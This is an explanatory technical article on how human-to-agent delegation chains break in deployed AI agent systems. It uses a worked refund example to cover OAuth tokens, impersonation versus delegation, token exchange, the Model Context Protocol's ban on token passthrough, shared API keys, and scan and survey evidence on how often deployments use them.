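# Where human-to-agent delegation chains break in deployed agent systems

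## From a person's permission to an agent's API call

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose actions and carries them out by calling other programs, usually through application programming interfaces (APIs). An agent often acts under a person's authority, such as when a manager asks it to issue a refund or an engineer asks it to change a database. The *authorizing person* is the human whose request or permission an action depends on. A *delegation chain* is the sequence of grants that leads from that person, through one or more agents and servers, to the final action. A *hop* is one step in the chain, where one component hands a task or a credential to the next.

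A delegation chain breaks when the system receiving a call cannot identify the person who authorized it or the agent that made it. The call often succeeds anyway because its credential is valid, but the system cannot apply rules that depend on the person, and its log records the wrong name or none. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, describes the result as an action that is "authenticated but semantically detached from the original authorization".

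### A refund in four hops

Alice manages a support team at an online shop. A customer has returned a kettle, and Alice asks the company's assistant to refund the $86 for order 4471. The assistant is a general-purpose agent with no access to money, so it passes the task to a billing agent. The billing agent calls a refund server, a program that offers refund tools to agents. The refund server calls the company's payments API, which moves the money.

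That makes four hops: Alice to the assistant, the assistant to the billing agent, the billing agent to the refund server, and the refund server to the payments API. Suppose the shop lets support managers refund up to $200 and sends anything else to finance. The payments API enforces that limit, so the call it receives must identify Alice as the requester. If something goes wrong, the shop also needs to know that an agent issued the refund, and which one.

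The refund server uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) calls the industry standard for connecting agents to applications. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) defines three roles. The *host* is the application that contains the language model, holds the conversation and handles the user's authorization decisions. One or more *clients* run inside the host, and each talks to exactly one server. A *server* offers tools, such as "create a refund", and can run on the same machine as the host or elsewhere on the internet. In Alice's case, the billing agent is the host, and one of its clients connects to the refund server.

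By design, the protocol gives a server only the context it needs and keeps the full conversation with the host. So the refund server receives an order number and an amount, but not the message in which Alice asked for the refund. For her identity to get further down the chain in a form that others can check, it has to be sent with the credential.

### Logins, keys and service accounts

A credential, such as a password, is data that a program presents to show that it may make a request. Applications used to ask people for their passwords in order to use their accounts. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) lists the problems with this. The application had to store the password and had far more access to the account than it needed. The owner could not cut off one application without changing the password, which cut off all the others too.

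OAuth, the standard that Hardt and colleagues are revising, replaces the password with an *access token*, a credential with limited permissions and a limited lifetime. In their example, a budgeting service reads a customer's transactions at a bank. The customer logs in at the bank's server, which then gives the budgeting service a token, so the service never handles the password.

The refund involves all four OAuth roles. Alice is the *resource owner*, who can grant access. The billing agent is the *client*, which requests access. (An MCP client acts as an OAuth client, so the two uses of the word mostly coincide.) The refund server is the *resource server*, which accepts tokens and answers requests. The company's login system is the *authorization server*, which issues the tokens.

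Suppose the billing agent has never worked for Alice before. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out a login that, with some detail left out, goes like this:

1. The billing agent's client calls the refund server without a token. The server refuses, and its reply points to a document that identifies the authorization server.
2. The client opens Alice's browser at the authorization server. The link specifies the refund server as the place where the client wants to use the token, and it includes a value derived from a one-time secret that the client keeps to itself.
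3. Alice logs in and approves the access.
4. The authorization server sends her browser back to the client with a code.
5. The client trades the code and the one-time secret for an access token. Somebody who had intercepted only the code could not do this.
6. The client attaches the token to every request it makes to the refund server, which must check that the token is valid and that the authorization server issued it for the refund server in particular.

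The result is a *user-scoped token*, which is tied to one named user, has limited permissions, and expires. The refund server does not issue it. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, the authorization server handles the grant, while the MCP server validates the token and applies its permissions along with any local policy.

Authorization is optional in MCP, and the login described above is meant for servers that clients reach over HTTP. A local server, which exchanges messages with the host through standard input and output, should instead take its credentials from its environment, for example from a configuration variable that holds an API key.

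A *static API key* is a long-lived secret string that identifies an account or a project. Google Cloud's *Why and when to use API keys* explains that a key identifies the calling project, meaning the application or site, while an authentication token identifies the person using it. If the refund server calls the payments API with such a key, the API can check the key against its list and work out which project to bill, but the key contains no information about Alice. The API also can't distinguish the intended agent from anyone else who has obtained the key, a point Surapani and colleagues make about keys in general.

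A *service account* is an account made for software rather than a person. It is better than a bare key in some respects, since the shop can give the billing agent its own account, with separate permissions and log entries. But Google Cloud's *Tokens overview* notes that a token for a workload (a running piece of software) encodes only the client's identity. The software acts on its own behalf, so if the refund request uses the service account `billing-agent`, the payments API receives the billing agent's identity but not Alice's.

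Both an API key and an ordinary access token are usually *bearer tokens* in the broad sense that anyone who holds them can use them. The advantage of Alice's token over an API key is that it identifies her, grants less access and expires sooner.

### Inside a token

Many authorization servers issue tokens as JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), which are short lists of named fields with a digital signature. This is what a good token for the last hop of Alice's refund could look like after decoding:

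```json
{
  "iss": "shop-login",
  "sub": "alice",
  "act": { "sub": "billing-agent" },
  "aud": "payments-api",
  "scope": "refunds:create",
  "exp": 1796479500
}
```

`iss` is the issuer, here the shop's authorization server. `sub` (subject) is the user for whom the agent makes the call, and `act` (actor) is the agent. `aud` (audience) is the service for which the authorization server made the token, and only that service should accept it. `scope` lists the permissions, and `exp` is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 14:05 UTC on 5 December 2026.

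When the refund server presents this token, the payments API checks the signature, the audience field and the expiry time, then looks up Alice's refund limit, all without contacting Alice. Some access tokens are opaque strings instead, and the receiving service can send the string to the authorization server to get the same fields.

The name in `sub` is only as reliable as the login behind it. Hardt and colleagues point out that OAuth is an authorization protocol and does not define how to authenticate a user; it leaves that to the authorization server or an added standard such as OpenID Connect. The scope is also coarse. `refunds:create` covers every refund the payments API would let Alice make, so the token shows that the billing agent may create refunds for her, but not that she asked for $86 on order 4471. Surapani and colleagues make the same complaint about a scope like `email.send`,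 which specifies neither the recipient nor the task.

### The same refund under impersonation and under delegation

Now take the `act` line out of the token:

```json
{
  "iss": "shop-login",
  "sub": "alice",
  "aud": "payments-api",
  "scope": "refunds:create",
  "exp": 1796479500
}
```

The refund still goes through, and Alice's $200 limit still applies, but nothing in the token identifies an agent. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines this as *impersonation*. The agent acts with a credential that names only the user, so it is "indistinguishable" from the user within the rights that the token covers. With the `act` line in place, the credential names both the user and the agent, which is *delegation*. The agent then keeps its own identity, and everybody understands that it is representing the user.

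The difference is easiest to see in the payments API's log. Under impersonation the entry might read:

```text
14:02:11  refund  order=4471  amount=86.00  user=alice
```

Under delegation it can read:

```text
14:02:11  refund  order=4471  amount=86.00  user=alice  actor=billing-agent
```

Under impersonation, a refund issued by the agent produces the same log entry as one Alice entered herself in the payments dashboard. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, describes how services often log an agent's call as if the user had made it. South proposes a token that identifies both the user, in `sub`, and the agent, in `act` or the related field `azp`.

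Jones and colleagues treat impersonation as a legitimate option, and an authorization server can limit it to a few permissions, a few minutes, or a single use. A payments API built for human users needs no changes to support it, because the API receives what looks like an ordinary user's token and can keep applying every rule about Alice. But if the shop decides that no agent may refund more than $50 without a second approval, the payments API can enforce that rule only under delegation, because an impersonation token doesn't show that an agent is making the request.

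A token may also contain a `client_id` field, but this is a weak way to identify the agent because it identifies only the registered application. If the shop runs six agents under one registered application, all six have the same `client_id`. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), an individual proposal to the body that maintains OAuth, argues that existing standards give no consistent way to represent the actor across different kinds of token. It proposes keeping three fields distinct: `client_id` for the registered application, `sub` for the party who gave the authorization, and `act.sub` for the party exercising it.

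A service account fits neither description, incidentally. When software acts purely on its own behalf there is nobody to impersonate and nobody to represent.

### Trading one token for another

Alice's login produced a token whose audience is the refund server. The payments API is a different service, so it should reject that token. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids the refund server from forwarding the token, a practice called *token passthrough*. The refund server therefore needs a separate token to call the payments API.

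The refund server can get a token for the next service in more than one way. South observed in October 2025 that MCP had not fully standardized how a server logs in to the services behind it, and that developers often wrote their own methods. One standard method is *token exchange*, defined in RFC 8693, which lets a server trade a token it has received for a new one meant for the next service. The authorization server makes the exchange.

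To keep the example to a single exchange, suppose that the refund server and the billing agent belong to one deployment, which the shop has registered under the identity `billing-agent`. Suppose also that the payments API accepts tokens from the same authorization server. The refund server then sends a request that contains, in simplified form:

```text
grant_type      token exchange
subject_token   Alice's token, made for the refund server
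actor_token     a token that identifies billing-agent
audience        payments-api
scope           refunds:create
```

The `subject_token` represents the person for whom the request is made, and the `actor_token` represents the party that will act. The refund server also authenticates itself to the authorization server, for example with an identifier and a secret. The standard lets each deployment decide whether to require this authentication, but Jones and colleagues warn that without it, anyone who had stolen Alice's token could exchange it for tokens for other services.

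The authorization server validates both tokens, then decides whether this agent may act for this user. To decide, it can check Alice's token for a `may_act` field, which may list `billing-agent` as a party allowed to act for her. If the policy permits the exchange, the authorization server copies Alice from the subject token into `sub`, copies the billing agent from the actor token into `act`, sets the audience to the payments API, and signs the result. This is the six-field token shown earlier, and the refund server attaches it to the refund call. Alice does not have to log in again, and the new token can grant less access and expire sooner than her original token. In the standard's example, it lasts sixty seconds.

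The agent's identity is easily lost at this point. The `actor_token` is optional, and without it, Jones and colleagues note, the exchange can yield only impersonation, not delegation. Even when a request includes both tokens, the authorization server's policy determines whether the issued token names both the user and the agent. The example in the main body of the standard, with the sixty-second token, omits the actor token, so the decoded result contains a user and no actor. A developer who copied it would have a secure exchange and a correct audience, but the token would not identify the agent. The example that names both is in an appendix.

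Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (2026) describes another arrangement, in which the authorization server includes the resource, the MCP client and the MCP server in the new token so the final service can take all three into account. If the refund server had its own identity, separate from the billing agent's, then under RFC 8693 the refund server would become the current actor and the billing agent would move into a nested `act` entry.

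The exchange also leaves the old and new tokens independent of each other. If the shop revokes Alice's original token a second later, the new one does not automatically stop working, although an authorization server may add that feature. A short expiry on the new token limits how long it can be used after the revocation.

The tools for delegation over one hop exist and are reasonably good. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards for agents, also concludes that OAuth handles a single hop well but lacks a way to chain delegation over several.

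### Three questions for the receiving system

Surapani and colleagues would have a system ask whose authority an agent is using, for what task, through which chain, against which endpoint, under what constraints and with what evidence. For finding out where a delegation chain has broken, three questions are enough:

1. Does the receiving system learn who asked?
2. Does it learn which agent acted?
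3. What proves either?

Here is how the payments API fares with each credential the refund server might have used:

| Credential | Who asked | Which agent acted | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static API key | Unknown | Unknown, beyond a project or account | Possession of the key |
| Service account token | Unknown | `billing-agent`, if no other software shares the account | Issuer's signature, for the account only |
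| User-scoped token, impersonation | Alice | Unknown | Issuer's signature, for Alice only |
| User-scoped token, delegation | Alice | `billing-agent` | Issuer's signature, for both |

A signature on a bearer token shows that the authorization server put the names in it. It does not show that the program presenting the token is the one it was issued to, because the token also works for anyone who steals it. The payments API can still use the signature to check that the caller did not make up the names.

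A link in the chain can fail in several ways. It can be *missing*, as when the refund is issued with an API key and no person is identified. It can *point to the wrong person*. If an engineer named Bob built the billing agent and left it running on his own login, the payments API applies Bob's refund limit and logs Bob's name. A link can be *unproven*, as when the refund server calls the API with a shared key and adds a text field that reads `requested_by: alice`. The name is correct in this case, but any program with the key could have written it. A link can also *omit the agent*, as happens in impersonation.

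One call can have more than one of these faults. If the refund server used Bob's token and also filled in the text field, the payments API would receive the wrong name in the signed token and the correct name, without proof, in the text field.

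## How many deployments use shared keys and service accounts

The evidence on how often agents use shared keys and service accounts is indirect. Two research projects scanned the public internet for MCP servers, and several companies paid for surveys in which people described their own organizations' practices. The scans and surveys count static keys or shared accounts, but whether a static key breaks the delegation chain depends on who else uses it.

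### Alice's refund with a shared key

Suppose the refund server calls the payments API with a key named `shop-backend`. Thirty people in support and finance use the assistant, and a nightly script that corrects duplicate charges uses the same key. Part of the payments API's log might look like this:

```text
01:30:00  refund  order=4388  amount=86.00   key=shop-backend
14:02:11  refund  order=4471  amount=86.00   key=shop-backend
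14:02:19  refund  order=4502  amount=310.00  key=shop-backend
```

The script issued the first refund, Alice asked for the second, and Carol in finance asked for the third. The calls don't show the payments API where each refund originated, and the API can't enforce Alice's $200 limit. Carol is allowed to refund $310, so the key has to permit at least that much, and Alice's requests carry the same permission as Carol's. The refund server could check the limit before calling the payments API, but the API couldn't verify that it had.

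An investigator could try to match these entries against the refund server's log, if that server recorded its users. Matching works fairly well for three refunds but badly when several happen in the same second.

A shared key also can't be revoked for just one user. Suppose an attacker takes over Alice's session and the shop wants the payments API to refuse her requests. With user-scoped tokens, the API could block Alice without affecting Carol. If they share a key, the shop must either leave it working or disable it for everyone, including the nightly script. Control Institute's *AI Agent Identity vs. Shared API Keys*, a guide for compliance teams, calls this the collateral damage problem and accepts shared credentials only as a temporary exception with an expiry date.

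The shop can still disable Alice's login to the assistant, which stops new requests through that login, but copies of the key keep working. If an engineer who left last year still has the `shop-backend` key in a file, it will work until somebody replaces it in every program that uses it.

A service account shared by several agents causes much the same trouble. DataRobot's *What a first-class agent identity actually is* points out that the agents all look identical and that revoking one agent's access revokes it for all of them. A separate account for the billing agent would let the shop shut off only that agent, but Alice's refunds and Carol's would still look the same.

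### A key that belongs to one person

Now suppose Alice runs a private agent on her laptop and creates a key for it from her own account in the payments dashboard. The key is still a static string with no name in it, but the payments API keeps a record that it belongs to Alice. When the agent makes a call, the API looks up the key, applies Alice's $200 limit and logs her name.

WorkOS, which sells login and access software, recommends user-owned keys for personal agents. Each key has at most its owner's permissions and stops working when the owner's company removes their account. WorkOS contrasts these with organization-wide keys, which no individual owns.

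A static key can therefore preserve the link to the authorizing person. It usually doesn't identify the agent, unless Alice creates and labels a separate key for each one. The key may also last for years, and the link to Alice is reliable only as long as she doesn't share the key. If she pastes it into an agent that her whole team uses, the payments API will apply her limit to her colleagues' refunds and log them all under her name, because it can't detect that the key is now shared.

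A count of servers that accept static keys therefore includes some chains that still lead to the right person.

### A scan of 7,973 MCP servers

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, surveyed how publicly reachable MCP servers authenticate their clients. They first searched FOFA and Shodan, which index internet-connected machines and services, for traces typical of MCP, such as the header name `mcp-session-id` or the command `tools/list`. They excluded ordinary web pages and merged results with the same IP address and port, which left 28,715 candidates.

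A script then sent each candidate the `initialize` message that opens an MCP session, and kept the candidate only if it replied in the protocol's format. That left 7,973 live servers:

| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Among the 4,740 servers that ask for any credential at all, almost half ask for a static one.

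Two researchers independently reviewed a random sample of 100 servers from the final set to estimate the false positive rate. They found one false positive, a service that replied in a similar format but offered no valid MCP tools. Given one error in 100, the true rate could be as high as about 5%, which would still leave more than 7,500 real servers.

That review tested whether each endpoint was an MCP server. The authentication labels also contain some errors, which Zhou and colleagues found when they selected OAuth servers for closer testing. Of the 1,118 that let clients register automatically, 32 needed no authentication. Another 387 were redundant, for example because several addresses led to one deployment. The 7,973 endpoints therefore represent fewer than 7,973 deployments, and nobody knows whether duplicates are equally common in the other two groups.

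Many of the open servers may also matter little. Zhou and colleagues inspected a random sample and found mostly tests and demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one was a real customer database. Its operator had meant it for internal use but mistakenly put it online without authentication, so anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with customers' names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. Zhou and colleagues reported the flaw, which is now listed in the public catalog of vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-61510.

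In a case like that, neither the MCP server nor any service behind it receives the identity of the user who made the request or the agent that acted. A server that doesn't require credentials from its clients normally has no user credential to pass on, so it must use its own account to access other systems.

The OAuth group looks more like serious business use. Strict enterprise access controls kept Zhou and colleagues from testing 316 of the 1,118 servers they had selected. If demonstrations are concentrated in the open group and companies in the OAuth group, OAuth's share among deployments that handle real data is probably higher than 30%, though the scan can't show how much higher.

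### Why a second scan found so little OAuth

Padilla (2026) reports much worse results in *Exposed by Design*, where 380 of the 414 servers he put through active security tests (91.8%) lacked OAuth. Working alone, he gathered candidates in July 2026 from eleven sources, including software registries, MCP directories, certificate records and internet search engines. He confirmed 640 unique servers over four runs, and the 414 he tested were drawn from these.

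It is tempting to compare that figure with the 40.55% from Zhou and colleagues, but the two measure different things. A server that lacks OAuth may still ask for an API key. Here are both studies on the same terms:

| | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
|---|---|---|
| No OAuth | 5,545 of 7,973 (69.5%) | 380 of 414 (91.8%) |
| No credential needed | 3,233 of 7,973 (40.5%) | 106 of 464 (22.8%) |

The second row for Padilla comes from his July 21 run, the only one for which he reports how many servers need no credential. By that measure, his servers were less open than those of Zhou and colleagues. Padilla sometimes calls the 91.8% "unauthenticated", but his count doesn't support that label. He adds that the static tokens in his vulnerability reports were often empty or easy to guess, so some servers that nominally ask for a credential are open in practice.

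That leaves a gap of 22 percentage points in the first row, and Padilla's sampling explains much of it. To confirm a server, his scanner sent the opening message without a credential and required a successful reply. It kept servers that returned an authentication error on the candidate list but did not test them. An OAuth server that follows the login described for Alice refuses this first call and points the client to the authorization server. Padilla therefore excluded many of the servers that use OAuth properly and found little OAuth among the rest.

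He states in his section on research ethics that he tested only servers anyone could reach without authentication and attempted no credentials. That was sensible, since he was sending attack payloads to other people's machines, but the 91.8% therefore covers only servers open enough to test and is a poor estimate for MCP servers in general.

Of the 464 servers Padilla confirmed on July 21, 193 were gone three days later. He attributes most of this to temporary deployments, such as previews, test runs and developers' laptops. A scan on any given day will include many of these temporary servers, which is another reason not to read either study as a census of business systems.

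### What a scan from outside misses

Neither study covers servers on companies' internal networks. The refund server in Alice's shop would probably be one of these, since nobody outside the shop has reason to call it. Internal servers might have better authentication because a security team manages them, or worse because their builders trust the network. The exposed customer database, an internal server with no authentication, is a small piece of evidence for the second possibility.

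Local servers can't be scanned either, because they have no network address. Padilla thinks they may be the majority of all MCP deployments. If the API key in a local server's configuration is the user's own private key, it can preserve the link to that user.

Both scans examined only how a client gains access to an MCP server. For delegation chains, their largest omission is the credential the server uses to call the services behind it. If the refund server were public and asked Alice to log in through OAuth, Zhou and colleagues would count it among the 30.45%. It could still call the payments API with `shop-backend`, and the chain would break one hop later. Of the 119 OAuth servers that Zhou and colleagues could test fully, 81 have a later hop, connecting to other services through delegated authorization.

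Counting servers that accept static tokens can also overstate how many deployments share keys. Such a server may give each user a separate token and record who holds it. Zhou and colleagues note that static credentials are common in single-user deployments, and an outside observer can't tell whether one person or a thousand people use a server's only key.

### What organizations report about themselves

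Surveys can gather information from inside companies, but they rely on what employees know and choose to report. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) presents the most detailed one. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a nonprofit industry association, ran it online in January 2026 and received 228 responses from IT and security professionals. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the project and co-wrote the questionnaire with CSA.

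One question was how an agent's identity is typically represented when it performs an action. The last two columns here are inferences from each answer about what a receiving system would learn:

| Answer | Respondents | Who asked | Which agent acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application or workload identity | 52% | Unknown | Known only if each agent has its own |
| Shared or generic service account | 43% | Unknown | Unknown |
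| The agent's own dedicated identity | 36% | Unknown, unless the credential also names a person | Known |
| A human user's identity | 31% | A person, perhaps the wrong one | Unknown |
| Unsure | 12% | | |

The percentages add up to 174, so many respondents gave more than one answer. The 43% are organizations where shared accounts are among the usual arrangements. An organization with one old agent on a shared account and fifty agents with their own identities could be counted under both answers, so the figure doesn't measure the share of agents or calls that use shared accounts.

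A much lower share of respondents, 11%, chose a shared or generic account when CSA asked in the same survey how an agent's access is typically determined. Predefined rules came first with 25%, followed by the permissions of the human requesting the action with 23% and the agent's own permissions with 18%. Another 4% said that access is not explicitly scoped, and 16% were unsure. The answers add up to 97%, which suggests that each respondent could pick only one. The two questions measure different things, since an agent might log in through a shared account while some other rule determines what it may do. Still, many organizations seem to use shared accounts for agents, while far fewer use them as the main arrangement.

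The 31% figure for human identities is also ambiguous, because it covers both an agent that acts as Alice when Alice asks and one that uses Bob's login no matter who asks. In either case, the agent may be hard to tell from a person. NIST, the US standards agency, raises the same problem about consumers who share their credentials with an agent.

Postman, which makes software for building and testing APIs, surveyed nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives (Pogorelec, 2026, *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running*). About three in ten said their agents share credentials with other API clients. About four in ten had not worked out how credentials and identity should work for agents. About a third of the companies already gave every agent its own identity.

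Those three shares add up to about 100%, so they may be alternative answers to one question, though Pogorelec doesn't give the wording. Only a quarter of the organizations had agents calling their APIs in production, yet more than six in ten respondents described a definite practice, either shared or separate credentials. Unless Postman asked only a smaller group, many of those answers must be about pilots, internal tests or plans.

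The survey also compared companies by whether they are "API-first", meaning that they design an API before the software around it. Among companies that call themselves API-first, 43.2% let agents share ordinary credentials, against 23.0% of those that aren't API-first at all. The API-first companies were also more likely to give every agent its own identity, and they run many more agents. A plausible explanation is that fewer of them are still undecided, which would raise both figures. Postman's researchers warn that this is only a correlation, and that the API-first group contains more executives and directors, who may not know what their teams do day to day.

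A third, less well-supported figure appears in BriefGlance's *AI Agent Security Gap Threatens Compliance, Fuels Identity Overhaul*, a short news summary, which reports that 44% of organizations in another CSA survey use static API keys for agents or plan to. The figure combines current use with plans and doesn't separate shared keys from personal ones.

### How far to trust the sponsors

Each of these surveys has a sponsor with a product to sell. Aembit paid for the January survey, and Strata Identity commissioned the one that produced the 44% figure. Token Security, another company in the same business, commissioned a further survey, in which the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) reported that 82% of organizations had unknown agents on their systems. Postman sells Passport, which Chehab (2026) presents as the solution to scattered API keys in *Enterprises*, a post on the company's blog. The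 post appeared six weeks before Pogorelec's article on Postman's survey, in which the company's first recommendation is to give every agent its own identity.

None of this suggests that anybody invented responses. CSA's own analysts did the analysis for Aembit and published results that don't help the sponsor much. A sponsor has more influence over which questions go into a survey and which answers become headlines than over the responses themselves.

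In the January survey, Baron reports that 32% of organizations can "very clearly" distinguish the actions of agents from those of humans. The other 68% includes anyone who would have said "fairly clearly". In the executive summary, Baron drops the word "very" and reports that 68% "cannot clearly distinguish" the two. The Cloud Security Alliance's press release repeats this wording in its title, *More than two thirds of organizations cannot clearly distinguish AI agent from human actions*. Aembit, the survey's sponsor, puts the same 68% under the heading "Organizations can't clearly tell who did what" in the *Agent Identity Report* on its website.

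Of the same respondents, 69% agreed that they can trace an agent's action back to its context or initiator, a result that made no headline. This figure also deserves some suspicion, because only 25% agreed strongly, people tend to agree with survey statements, and "context or initiator" would cover a log that records the task but not the person. Still, a reader who saw only the 68% would get a much darker view than the full results support.

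The samples may also be unrepresentative. The 43% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points if CSA had chosen its 228 organizations randomly, but nothing indicates that it did. People who answer an online survey about agent security may differ from people who ignore it. Postman's larger sample reduces chance error but not this bias. Several of its respondents may also work for the same company, so three in ten respondents is not necessarily three in ten organizations.

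Some respondents may also not know how many programs share a key. In Baron's report, 33% were unsure how often their agents' credentials change, and 63% agreed that teams in their organization describe agents inconsistently.

Even so, the surveys support the broad conclusion that agents commonly share credentials with each other or with other software. Respondents have little reason to invent a practice that security guidance discourages. AWS, for example, lists shared API keys for agents as an anti-pattern. The two surveys also used different questionnaires and reached different kinds of people, but found similar results. Only 36% of organizations give agents their own identity in one survey, and "about a third" do in the other.

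The exact percentages are much less reliable. Even accurate ones would not answer the central question of how often a receiving system gets the names of both the person and the agent, because an agent with its own identity can still call the payments API without naming Alice. Neither Baron nor Pogorelec reports that figure in their published results.

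## Tool servers that forward the user's token

An MCP server that has identified Alice still has to log in to the service behind it. The refund server could call the payments API with a shared key, but then the call wouldn't identify her. If she logged in through OAuth, the server already has a token that identifies her, and attaching it to the payments call takes almost no work.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) forbids *token passthrough*, which its *Security Best Practices* defines as a server accepting a client's token without checking that the token is meant for that server, then passing it to the API behind the server.

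### What the payments API receives

Suppose the billing agent's client asks the shop's authorization server for a token for the payments API, when it should have asked for one for the refund server. Alice approves, and the client sends this token to the refund server:

```json
{
  "iss": "shop-login",
  "sub": "alice",
  "client_id": "billing-agent",
  "aud": "payments-api",
  "scope": "refunds:create payouts:create",
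  "exp": 1796482800
}
```

The refund server should compare `aud` with its own address and refuse the token. It skips that check, builds the request for order 4471 and attaches the token unchanged. The payments API checks the signature, the expiry time and the audience, and finds nothing wrong. It then records:

```text
14:02:11  refund  order=4471  amount=86.00  user=alice  client=billing-agent
```

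Alice's $200 limit applies, and the log entry contains her name and the application registered as the billing agent. The entry doesn't mention the refund server, although that server wrote the request. If a bug in the refund server had turned $86 into $186, an investigator using the log would look at Alice and the billing agent. A delegation token with an `act` field for the billing agent would leave the same gap, because the token doesn't change after it leaves the client.

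Forwarding can also succeed because the payments API doesn't check the token's audience. Suppose the client correctly asked for a token for the refund server. The refund server confirms that the token was issued for it, then forwards the token anyway. A payments API that checks only the signature and expiry time will issue the refund. This is more dangerous, because such an API may also accept tokens that Alice obtained for unrelated services. If she logs in to a server that orders the team's lunch, and its tokens carry a general scope such as `write`, whoever controls that server might be able to issue refunds in her name.

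In its November 2025 revision, the Model Context Protocol (2025) requires servers to reject tokens meant for any other recipient. It also requires a separate token for any API behind the server, so a server that correctly checks a token's audience and then forwards that token still violates the specification.

### Losing the server or losing Alice

A common alternative is to give the refund server its own service account at the payments API. No token gets forwarded, and the log entry becomes:

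```text
14:02:11  refund  order=4471  amount=86.00  account=refund-server
```

Now the API can identify the server that called it but not Alice, so it can't apply her limit. If the shop mainly wants to know who asked for a refund, the forbidden design, forwarding her token, works better than this permitted one.

The service account also creates a *confused deputy*, a program that has more authority than its caller and can be led to use that authority on the caller's behalf. Suppose Dave works in the warehouse and isn't allowed to issue refunds. If he can reach the refund server and it doesn't check his permissions, it sends his request under the same account as Alice's, and the payments API issues the refund.

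*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studies how often MCP servers fail to tell their callers apart. An analysis tool traced each server's code from an incoming tool call to a sensitive operation, such as running a command, and looked for a check that applied to the caller. Where a server stored an earlier authorization, the tool also made some live calls to test whether they succeeded without a new one. Of 6,137 servers, 2,846 (46.4%) had missing, cached or reused authorization.

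In the cached case, the server keeps the credential from one person's authorization and uses it for every later call, no matter who makes it. This does little harm on a laptop where only the owner's agent can reach the server. The 46.4% is therefore closer to the share of servers that would use one caller's credential for another's requests if they had several callers than to the share that let strangers in now. But some cases are clearly serious. Among 87 popular open-source projects related to MCP, Huang and colleagues found eight with authentication problems that could let an attacker run commands on the server.

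They also describe services behind MCP servers as authorizing requests "based solely on the MCP server's identity". That is true of the refund server with a service account, but not of MCP servers in general, since many obtain a separate token for each user.

A developer who gives up passthrough therefore needs another way to tell downstream services that a request is for Alice. In November 2025, the developer peteski22 complained in *MCP's Identity Crisis* that the specification at the time banned passthrough but gave servers no standard way to authenticate to the services behind them. As a result, peteski22 argued, even official implementations couldn't follow the stated best practices.

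### Do the reasons for the ban hold up?

The Model Context Protocol gives four groups of reasons for banning passthrough. Some of them apply only if the API doesn't check tokens properly, so suppose that the payments API checks every token's audience and that the client's token is meant for it.

One reason for the ban on forwarding tokens is that clients could bypass the tool server's controls. Suppose the refund server allows only one refund per order and rejects requests without a reason code. The billing agent holds a token that the payments API accepts, so an attacker who takes over the agent can call the API directly and skip both rules. The audience check doesn't prevent this, because the token was issued for the payments API. The risk begins when the client obtains the token, before the refund server forwards anything. The ban helps indirectly by removing the reason to give the client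 a payments token.

The argument from audit trails is stronger, because checking the audience doesn't put the refund server's name in the log. The payments API might record the caller's network address, which would help if no other program shared it, but an address is a poor substitute for an identity in a signed token. According to the Model Context Protocol, the MCP server may also be unable to tell its own clients apart, because it may not be able to read a token meant for another service. That depends on the token format. The refund server can read `alice` and `billing-agent` in the token above, even though it should reject that token.

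The same heading also includes the risk that a thief with a stolen token could use the MCP server as a proxy to take data. If the payments API is on the public internet, the thief can call it directly and gains little from the proxy. But if the API accepts connections only from the shop's own network, a refund server that forwards any token it receives lets the thief reach it.

Audience checks largely prevent an attacker who compromises one service from using its tokens at others. Tokens stolen from the refund server would work only at the payments API, but they might still allow too much, since the example token also permits payouts. With token exchange, a compromised refund server could still request tokens for the payments API, but the authorization server could limit them to refunds and make them expire within a minute.

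Forwarding a token can also give an untested server the trust granted to a tested agent, which audience checks don't address. For example, the payments API may allow the billing agent 100 refunds a minute because the shop has tested that program. Forwarded requests carry the agent's `client_id`, so they get the same allowance even if an untested server wrote them.

The remaining reason is that a server that only relays requests today may need its own controls later, and separate tokens make those easier to add. This is sensible advice whatever the API checks, but it helps developers avoid extra work later rather than fix a present weakness.

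### How the rules changed

MCP names its revisions by date. The rules on logins and forwarded tokens developed like this:

| Revision | Authorization | Server must check the audience | Forwarding the client's token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024-11-05 | No framework | No rule | No rule |
| 2025-03-26 | OAuth 2.1, optional | No explicit rule | No explicit rule |
| 2025-06-18 | OAuth 2.1, optional | Yes | Forbidden |
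| 2025-11-25 | OAuth 2.1, optional | Yes | Forbidden |
| 2026-07-28 | OAuth 2.1, optional | Yes | Forbidden |

The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) lists the authorization framework as a March 2025 addition. Zhou and colleagues attribute its earlier absence to MCP's origins as a tool for connecting programs locally. In the March revision, authorization is optional, and HTTP implementations that support it "should" follow the OAuth rules (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Zhou and colleagues therefore overstate the requirement when they call the framework mandatory for servers that clients reach over HTTP.

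The March revision included a design that kept tokens separate. A server that relied on another company's login system stored that company's token, issued a different one to the client, and had to keep a secure record of which tokens belonged together. But the revision didn't forbid other designs, and its main example assumed that each MCP server would act as its own authorization server.

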